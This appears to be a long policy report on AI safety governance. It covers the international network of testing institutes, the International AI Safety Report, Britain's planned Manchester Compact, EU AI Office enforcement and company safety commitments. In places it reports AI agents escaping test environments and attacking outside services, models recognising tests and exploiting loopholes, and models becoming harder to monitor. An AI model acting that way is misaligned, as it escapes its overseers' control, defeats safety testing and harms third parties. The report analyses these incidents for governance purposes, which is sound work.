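The change of emphasis from safety to adoption is understandable, because most countries have no frontier developer, and in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than 10% of people use AI. A meeting about the dangers of models built in America and China gives these countries little to do. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote before the New Delhi summit that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion, and he called for fair access to computing power and data. But a broader agenda gives the few governments that could restrain a frontier developer less time to discuss doing so.

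Switzerland seems likely to keep the agenda broad. The other priority for Geneva is to use AI to drive innovation, wellbeing and social progress, as La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) reports. The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of meeting the summit's aims. It expects to spend almost six million Swiss francs.

The summits also compete with other AI governance initiatives. In July 2026, several thousand people from more than 170 countries attended the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI governance, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). CSIS pointed out in 2024 that each new initiative takes time from the same small group of officials who understand the subject.

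The UK institute helped to organise the early summits, but Britain would probably have had a similar body without them. The institute grew out of a taskforce on frontier models that the British government had set up months before the Bletchley summit. The institutes' network and the International AI Safety Report depended much more on governments meeting.

### A network for comparing tests

The Network has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy signed its founding statement in Seoul but did not become initial members. The statement set no specific goals but suggested that the institutes might coordinate research, share information, agree on best practices, and exchange or jointly develop tests.

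The network's members began with joint testing, because institutes can't pool results until they know they are measuring the same thing. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the scores.

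The second exercise examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every member except the United States among the participants. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of the AI models that graded the answers.

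This work is directly useful because attackers can translate their requests, which makes a safeguard that fails in Telugu a weakness everywhere. Few institutes have staff who could check ten languages on their own. The unreliable graders make it harder to compare countries. If a grader misses more harmful answers in Kiswahili than in French, a model will look safer in Kenya than in France even if it behaves identically in both.

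In July 2025 members tested AI agents. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information among the areas they covered. The participants focused on problems with the tests rather than on the models' scores, so the exercise helped testers more than it informed governments about any model.

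In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, CADE interprets the new name as a move towards rigorous, comparable testing and away from a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks.

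The change probably made it easier for the United States to stay, because an administration that dislikes international rules can still support better measurement. The US centre hosted the San Diego meeting, and in February 2026 NIST said the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. CSIS had made a similar argument in 2024, when it recommended the Network to Washington partly as a way to extend American leadership.

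### The best-practice document

The Network finished its first joint guidance in July 2026, 20 months after its first meeting. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, who test models for businesses and governments. It explains how to choose an existing test, run it and find faults in it.

Its most useful advice concerns comparisons. Evaluators should always grade answers by the same criteria, but they should not always give every model the same prompt. In this invented example, two institutes run the same test on two models. One uses a single standard prompt, and the other looks for the prompt that suits each model best:

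| | Standard prompt | Best prompt for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 65% | 80% |
| Model B | 70% | 72% |

The first institute would report that model B is better and the second would report that model A is, and neither would have made a mistake. A standard prompt shows how the models compare under identical conditions, while finding the best prompt for each shows how much they can do, which matters more if the worry is a determined attacker. Governments that saw only the rankings might think their experts disagreed about the facts.

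Under the guidance, evaluators should also check automated grading against human judgements on a representative sample, and record every change they make to a test and the effect of each change. These steps would catch some of the problems from the language exercise.

But the document leaves out most of the tests that have mattered in practice. It doesn't cover red-teaming, tests of agents, uplift studies, or tests of how a model tends to behave. Some of these methods led OpenAI to repair its safeguards in 2025 and Britain to warn companies about hacking in 2026. NAAIMES chose automated tests partly because new evaluators are likely to start with them. That choice is sensible for training new evaluators but less useful to an institute that already tests frontier models.

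The guidance shows some signs of wider use. Australia published it for its own evaluators the same month, in the Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The members' next guidance will focus particularly on agents, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Individual institutes have meanwhile published papers on related questions. France's paper recommends that testers short of money first ask which results would change someone's decision. Every institute could use that advice, because tests reduce risk only if they can affect decisions.

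### The International AI Safety Report

The Network compares methods, while the International AI Safety Report brings together existing scientific findings. The report's second edition came out in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and leads a writing team of more than 30 people, and over 100 experts contributed in all.

Outside specialists review early drafts of the report. A full draft then goes to senior scientific advisers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a panel member. The writers decide which comments to accept.

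Governments can therefore advise on the text but can't veto it. This makes the text harder to weaken, but it also leaves governments freer to ignore conclusions they never approved. The same applies to the developers that sent reviewers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, which could argue for gentler wording but not insist on it.

The British government commissioned the Report, and the UK institute provides operational support, according to a press release from the Office of the Chair, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The listed secretariat includes nine of the institute's staff and five from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The writers had full control of the content, but these ties make their independence harder to defend. Bengio also advises the UK institute's Alignment Project, which has given a grant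 to his organisation LawZero.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report is about "emerging risks" at the frontier, while the previous edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The new edition's central idea, the "evidence dilemma", is much like the choice CFG described between acting early on a guess and gathering information first. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

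Several findings in the International AI Safety Report bear directly on the institutes' work. Testing before release has become less reliable, according to the report, because models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report favours several layers of safeguards over any single one. Because some incidents are still expected, it also discusses how societies can absorb the damage, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure.

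The UK institute's cheating study that July gave further support to the report's warning about tests. The report's account of what models can do became outdated sooner, because it relied on evidence from before December 2025 and Mythos Preview arrived two months after publication. In that evidence, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and the report judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control altogether.

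An annual review can't avoid some delay. If the next edition appears in February 2027, the current edition's evidence, which predates December 2025, will be the latest in the series for up to 14 months. At the rate the UK institute estimated early in 2026, models' time horizon for hacking would grow about eightfold in that time.

Shorter updates can help, and Bengio's team published some in late 2025. Methods and explanations also stay useful for longer than scores, so a minister could still learn from the 2026 edition why a test that finds no problems proves little.

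### Has the Report changed any policy?

Ministers' praise for the Report is easier to find than evidence that it has influenced a particular law or company policy. In a foreword, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called it "an essential tool for policymakers and world leaders". Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety policies in 2025, but those companies acted before the 2026 edition came out. The first edition may have influenced some of them, as may the promises made in Seoul and new legislation.

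One possible sign of influence is the UK institute's letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's advice that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Bengio and colleagues had used the same phrase about technical safeguards, but it is a common one, and the institute also had plenty of its own test results to draw on.

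The letter does show how quickly scientific advice can work when it reaches someone with power. Burnham had it published the next day, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. He had other reasons too, including a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and conversations with the heads of AI companies. He was also acting on advice from his own government's experts, and it is easier to get one government to do that than to get two rival governments to act on a shared report.

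### When shared science is not enough

The case for convening rests on the assumption that governments fail to act together because they disagree about the facts. That is sometimes true, and shared evidence may have helped the Five Eyes cyber agencies agree on their joint warning in June 2026. But the Five Eyes countries are close allies, and issuing a warning required almost nothing of them.

Governments can also agree about a danger and still disagree about what to do. In a simple model, a government supports a limit on AI if

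probability of disaster × harm > cost of the limit

Science can bring governments closer on the probability of harm and its size, but the loss from a limit on AI development differs from country to country. Suppose everyone accepts that the probability is 2% and the harm is 100, in arbitrary units, so a limit that removed the danger would be worth 2. Britain, with few frontier developers, might lose 0.5 from the limit and support it. The United States might lose 5, mostly because Chinese companies could catch up, and oppose it. Further evidence would change the American position only if it raised the estimated probability above 5%. But if China accepted the same limit, the American loss might fall to 1.5, and the United States would support it too.

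These numbers are invented, but the White House's request in September 2026 to hold new models back from Britain fits the pattern. Both countries belonged to the Network, which Britain was coordinating. The reasons American officials gave did not depend on a scientific disagreement that better joint tests could have settled.

Shared measurement could still help with the last part of the example. America's cost falls only if it believes China is keeping to the agreement, and checking that would require tests both countries accept.

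### China inside the Report but outside the Network

China's closest equivalent to an institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which has linked existing universities and research organisations since February 2025. It is less like a single government laboratory than the British institute is. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) described an early version of it as China's AI Safety Network.

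Chinese experts take part in the Report at several levels. China nominated a member of the advisory panel, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, served as senior advisers. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, was in the writing group. The United States was not among the 29 nominating countries in 2026, although many American academics contributed.

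The positions are reversed in the Network, where the United States is a member and China is not. So neither of the two main scientific forums has official participation from both countries that lead in AI.

There are good arguments for bringing China into joint testing. Its developers make the best open-weight models, and if they ignore a testing practice, attackers can easily use their models instead. Without Chinese cooperation, the institutes can test these models only after release.

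The main objection to working with China on testing is that a test for dangerous abilities can reveal how to do something dangerous. The US centre also has a mandate to assess rival countries' AI, which would make its Chinese counterparts wary. A compromise is possible because much of the testing method isn't secret. According to AISI's summary, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper by the Canadian institute at ISED, describes "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain what they tested and how but withhold sensitive data on weapons, hacking and jailbreaks. The Network could work with China on those terms, starting with its published guidance on automated tests.

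### The planned Manchester Compact

Britain will next attempt an agreement at the G20, the group of leading economies, which includes both countries. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in December 2026 and will host the summit in Manchester in November 2027 (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). Burnham wants the summit to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

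- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first of these is the hardest, given the institute's advice that nobody can yet prove safety methods will work on stronger systems. Governments could turn the second and third into duties, but the fourth is an aspiration. The announcement does not say whether the compact would be legally binding.

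The UK institute is central to the plan. It is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. That expertise could help a government that can't afford its own testers more than another declaration would.

The obstacles are mostly political. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs the United States and China on board. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker" in September. The same week, *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reported that President Trump rejected the kind of global rules Burnham wanted. Britain was also building an AI defence partnership with Washington, which may make it less convincing to China as a broker.

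Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico analysis. The comparison is imperfect because Brown's colleagues had just lived through the 2008 crash and were already dealing with its effects, whereas most of the harm that worries the UK institute has yet to happen. Brown could also rely on national regulators to carry out what leaders agreed, but few countries have equivalent regulators for AI.

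Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek an international deal before it introduces a dedicated AI law. A common rule would be better for British companies than a national one. But Britain will be asking other countries to guarantee independent checks while its own institute still needs a company's permission to test a model.

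Time is also short. The Network needed 20 months to agree on guidance for the simplest kind of test, and Manchester is less than a year away, with Geneva in between. Incident reporting is the most promising place to start. California, New York, the EU and Trump's AI task force already ask for it in some form. A common definition and reporting deadline would commit Washington to much less than a limit on development would, and the reports would give every institute evidence that it can't get from its own tests.

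## The EU AI Office: a testing body with legal powers

An EU law already contains much of what Britain wants from a Manchester Compact. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess the risks and report serious incidents, and it lets the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), send experts to check. Since August 2026 the Office has been able to demand what the UK institute has to request, so the two offer the best comparison between an institute and a regulator. By early December, four months after gaining those powers, the Office had not finished a case.

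### What developers must do

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, including American ones. Lawmakers first meant to regulate only applications of AI, then added the underlying models after ChatGPT's launch in 2022 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). Every provider of a general-purpose model must now keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the material used in training.

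Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the buildings and machines that house it, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The risks, which resemble those on the UK institute's list, include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds threats to fundamental rights. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Euronews that the Office should not spend all its effort on hacking and loss of control just because those risks make headlines.

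The Act states these duties in general terms. A 2025 code of practice, drafted by Yoshua Bengio and other outside experts, spells out how a company can meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Most of the leading Western developers signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but Meta did not.

Signatories promise to reassess a model's risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. The code also covers how a company organises itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, under which a provider must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is sound. The provider must then give those people enough staff, money,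 information and computing power. A regulator can ask whether the employee who found a problem had any authority to delay the launch, which an outside tester can't learn from the finished model alone.

### What changed on 2 August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. In the meantime, it planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*. But it did not appoint the panel's 60 experts until June 2026, about ten months into that year.

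The Office can now demand information, test a model, order a company to correct a fault, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules on testing, which go well beyond the public parts of the American and British agreements. The Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the parameters that make it work), the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would let it watch the Commission's tests, which makes it harder for the company to prepare a model for them.

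In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the company broke the law. In ordinary proceedings, which are slower, the company has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so for any large developer the percentage is what counts:

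maximum fine = 3% × worldwide annual turnover

Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164.5 billion, which would put its maximum fine at about $4.9 billion. A fine imposed now would be based on revenue from a more recent year, so the limit would probably be higher.

For a company with annual sales above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of those sales, or about 11 days' worth. A developer that expects to gain more than that by launching early might risk the fine. Losing the European market could cost more. If a company made 20% of its sales in the EU (an invented figure), the revenue lost to a ban would match the maximum fine after about 55 days and keep growing.

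### The first real test

The first test of these powers began with incidents that happened before the Office had them. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service where programmers share code. The Act already required a report of the incident, and the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit one (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog" (The Next Web, *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*).

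In early September the Commission confirmed that it had sent its first requests for information to selected developers, which it did not name. It asked how well they protected their models against theft, what access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. The Commission sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies.

The requests about the escapes followed in October. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. Members of the scientific panel helped write the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific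 panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson who said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The report of planned investigations therefore rests on unnamed sources, and nobody has found that either company broke the law.

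### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies' best defence is probably Article 2(8), because the summer's incidents all happened during testing. Under the wording Apollo Research quotes, the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not cover development and testing, and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Office would not enforce the Act in the testing phase but could act once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both views and the Commission's comparison to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

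The comparison explains why someone should be responsible, but it doesn't settle what this law says. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so the harm did reach Europe. But the exemption depends on whether the model had gone on the market, not where the damage occurred. Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel described the Act to Soares as product legislation, built around the moment a company starts to sell something. It therefore applies awkwardly to a model that causes harm before anyone sells it.

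The Commission has also taken a broader position, telling Soares that the duties to assess and reduce risk run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. This suggests a safer legal route. A company that sells a model must have assessed its risks properly, and an escape during testing is obviously relevant to that assessment. The Commission could therefore penalise a careless assessment without claiming authority over the test itself. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report includes a similar argument, that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment. This route would not work for a model that the company never sells in Europe.

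Apollo Research has proposed another reading, in which the Act applies once a company puts an AI system to work internally, even if no customer uses it. That would cover an agent that writes a developer's code every day. This reading would be less useful in the Hugging Face case, because those agents were taking part in an evaluation.

So the first big case may depend on what a clause means rather than on whether the companies were careless. If a court ruled against the Commission, lawmakers would at least know what to fix. But until someone settles the clause's meaning, the Office's authority is least certain during development, which is when the accidents of 2026 happened.

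### How the Office compares with the UK institute

The Office is larger than the UK institute but has fewer people doing comparable work. It employs more than 140 staff, including just over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Next Web reported in July that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, but they also have to run a regulator.

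| | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | More than 100 | Most of a safety unit of just over 40 |
| Access to models | By agreement, often before release | By legal order since August 2026; reach over unreleased models disputed |
| Speed | Hours or days for many tests | Four months from new powers to a reported plan to investigate |
| What companies have shared | Prototypes and models without safeguards | Documents that the Office found insufficient |
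| If a company ignores it | No penalty | Orders, fines, removal from the EU market |

The comparison of speed is a little unfair, since investigators have to collect evidence that would stand up in court, and that takes longer than testing what a model can do. Even so, the UK institute and the NCSC warned British companies about GPT-6.2 Astra within three weeks of the end of testing, while the Commission was still assessing replies about break-ins from the summer.

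In the months before August, the Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The UK institute had no more legal power than the Office did then, but it tested Mythos Preview before deployment. Its skilled testers could help Anthropic, and evidently had more to offer than a future regulator did. Anthropic later offered the model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

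That advantage may now reverse. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that access would become mandatory in August where the Office needed it. When Anthropic left the UK institute out of its launch of Mythos 5.1 in September, the institute could do nothing. The Office might also have struggled to get access, since Anthropic offered the model only to American organisations and the Act's clearest powers concern models on the European market.

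Candour is harder for a regulator to obtain. In 2025 OpenAI showed the UK institute unfinished protections because it wanted help finding the holes. A company that tells a regulator about the same hole may be supplying evidence against itself. It has a financial reason to report an incident only if

chance of discovery × fine for hiding it > fine for reporting it

Suppose a hidden incident has a 20% chance of being discovered. For reporting to be the less expensive choice, the fine for hiding the incident must be more than five times the fine for reporting it. Fines are capped at 3% of turnover, so the Commission would have to keep fines for reported incidents below 0.6%. This calculation leaves out lawsuits and reputational damage, but it shows why the Commission should treat companies that report promptly far more leniently than those that hide incidents. If it punishes OpenAI and Anthropic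 harshly for incidents they disclosed, other companies may disclose less.

The Office can also improve the chance of discovering violations by letting people who work with AI developers report them through a secure channel. A report from an employee who knows about an unreported escape, for example, can be more useful than testing.

### Who does the testing?

The Office's public enforcement record so far contains questions but no test results. It expects to depend heavily on outsiders for testing. According to Bertuzzi (2026), these will mainly be the scientific panel and a pool of specialised AI safety firms. Under the regulation of July 2026, the Commission can appoint panel members directly, choose experts from a standing list or buy a service through ordinary procurement. It has not said what share of the testing its own staff will do, but 36 people could not examine every leading model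 in depth.

Hiring outside specialists is sensible because public bodies struggle to compete for staff, but independent specialists are hard to find. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months, and the firms that know frontier models best often learned about them by working with their developers. A strict reading of this requirement would exclude some of the most capable testers, while a loose one would give companies grounds to challenge the results.

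The pool of experts is also small. The European Commission's list of panel members includes Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, both private evaluators. It also includes Bengio, who helped draft the code, chairs the International AI Safety Report and advises the UK institute's Alignment Project. Their expertise is the reason to appoint them, but a mistake they share could pass from the science into the code and then into enforcement without anyone outside the group checking it.

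### Disclosure without a tester in California and New York

California and New York also regulate frontier developers, but neither state's law creates a government team to test models, so the states mostly have to trust companies' descriptions of their own models. California's Senate Bill 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours. California's maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation, about a five-thousandth of what the EU could demand from Meta on its 2024 revenue. But California's law is clearer than the EU's about internal use, which is close to the stage of development that European lawyers are arguing about. It makes large developers send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic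 risks from using their models internally.

### The case for a regulator

An institute that tests by invitation mostly works with companies that want testing, but the greatest danger may come from a company that doesn't. The two models with the weakest safeguards in FAR.AI's July ranking came from xAI and Google, which are not the institutes' longest-standing partners. A regulator can start with the weakest company on such a list. It can require answers from Meta, which declined to sign the code, and its requests remain in force even if a chief executive loses patience or a foreign government objects.

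Legal power also compensates for weaker testing, up to a point. In the earlier invented example, an institute with 90% access, 40% discovery and 50% action improved 18% of new releases. A regulator with complete access, whose orders companies obey 90% of the time, would match this with a discovery rate of only 20%:

100% × 20% × 90% = 18%

So the Office could be half as good as the UK institute at finding problems and still improve as many releases. If it became equally good, it would improve 36% of releases, twice as many as the UK institute.

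Some effects would also come before any investigation ended. A manager who wants more time for testing can point to the fines. Under the code, a company must name the people responsible for risk, so if something goes wrong it is harder for everyone to say it was somebody else's job.

### The case against

The invented example depends on a regulator using its powers, and the European record so far gives some reason to doubt that this will happen. By early December 2026, the duties on models with systemic risk had applied for 16 months. In that time OpenAI had failed to report an escape and agents from two companies had attacked outsiders, but the Commission had not announced any fines or restrictions under these rules. It could not impose either for the first 12 months, but that delay was part of the law's design.

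The Commission will probably remain cautious, because it has to expect a challenge to anything it does, starting with whether the Act applies to testing at all, and a reaction from Washington. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as it had when the EU applied its digital market rules. The UK institute depends on the same American companies, but it doesn't threaten them with fines, so it has less to defend.

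Regulation may also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Bertuzzi expects some advanced models to reach the EU a few weeks after other markets while companies finish their paperwork. That delay is a minor drawback if the paperwork makes the models safer. If it doesn't, European hospitals and security teams get useful tools later than everyone else, including attackers, with no safety benefit in return.

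The most serious objection is that legal powers alone don't give the Office knowledge about the models it regulates. In a letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes, three policy organisations pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The organisations support full enforcement, but they also ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, the Office may judge whether a company's documents are complete rather than whether its model is dangerous, so a dangerous model could pass.

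Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned in May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. More staff would help, and so would using the new powers on a small scale before the big cases end. The Commission could order full employee-level access to one model already on sale in Europe, where the research exemption is not in dispute, and pay an independent team to look for flaws. Comparing the results with those from voluntary testing would show whether testers find more flaws when the law guarantees them fuller access.

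## Voluntary commitments and private auditors

Outsiders can sometimes get deep access to a company without a legal order. In October 2026 Anthropic let six evaluators from METR work inside the company with much the same access as its own staff, because its chief executive had promised to. Companies can make such promises faster than a parliament can pass a law, and about matters that no law covers yet, but they usually also decide what counts as keeping them.

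### What companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies originally signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, including the leading American developers, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu AI of China, which makes the open GLM models. Four more companies joined later, including Nvidia.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. In it, the company would set the thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable, and explain how it would test for those risks and keep them below the thresholds. It promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so. The companies also promised to explain how outsiders such as governments took part in assessing the risks. But each company chose its own thresholds, so it could comply by setting them at levels it never expected to reach.

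The simplest test of compliance is whether a company published anything. METR's *Updates* entry for 8 February 2025, two days before the summit, lists eight companies with safety policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. All eight had signed at Seoul, so at least half of the original signatories met the deadline.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks that 12 companies had published by then against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so most could have improved a lot without devising new practices. Hardly any had put a number on the risk they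 would tolerate or said which AI capabilities would make them pause development.

A low score doesn't prove a company broke its promise, because the criteria went beyond what the companies had agreed to at Seoul. The study also graded documents rather than conduct. ARI criticizes conduct, saying that the three leading developers have each abandoned or worked around their own commitments. That complaint, if right, is more serious than a low score.

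Companies can also change the terms of their voluntary commitments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. A careful company has to revise its thresholds as it learns more, but outsiders need to judge whether it made each revision because of new evidence or because the old limit was inconvenient.

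### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is more specific about who should check a company's safety controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. First, the company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

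The Accord's signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. No foreign company signed it, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon, which had both signed at Seoul.

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable after a meeting with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

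| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say which technical safety controls it will introduce, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check its compliance |

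Deadlines make it easier to see when a company breaks a commitment. But as Stan points out, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet its deadline by hiring an auditor on December 31, before the auditor had examined anything. The standards due in January are internal, so two companies could both comply while holding themselves to very different rules.

A company that ignores the Accord faces no stated penalty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The government can still apply pressure informally. In June, an export order took Anthropic's two best models off the market. A company that told investors about an audit that never happened might also face a lawsuit under ordinary law. Neither is a dependable way to enforce a safety promise, because government pressure depends on what the president wants at the time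 and a lawsuit depends on someone discovering the false claim.

TechSpot adds that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. This combination is a serious weakness. Suppose an auditor has a probability *q* of passing a company whose controls don't work, and the company can hire *k* auditors and show people only the most favourable report. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, the chance of getting at least one clean report is

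1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

If *q*, the chance that an auditor gives a false pass, is 20%, a company that tries three auditors has about a 49% chance of getting at least one. Requiring companies to name each auditor in advance and publish every conclusion would remove most of the advantage of trying several, even if the detailed evidence stayed secret.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work shows what a private evaluator can do when a company cooperates. It reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

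Anthropic's next report, in August, ran to 186 pages. It raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to a commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR published three further assessments that autumn:

| Published | Subject | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
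| 20 October | Risk from misaligned models | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| 5 November | Risk from automated research | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact anything not already public |
| 5 November | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Same right; removed most of the best evidence |

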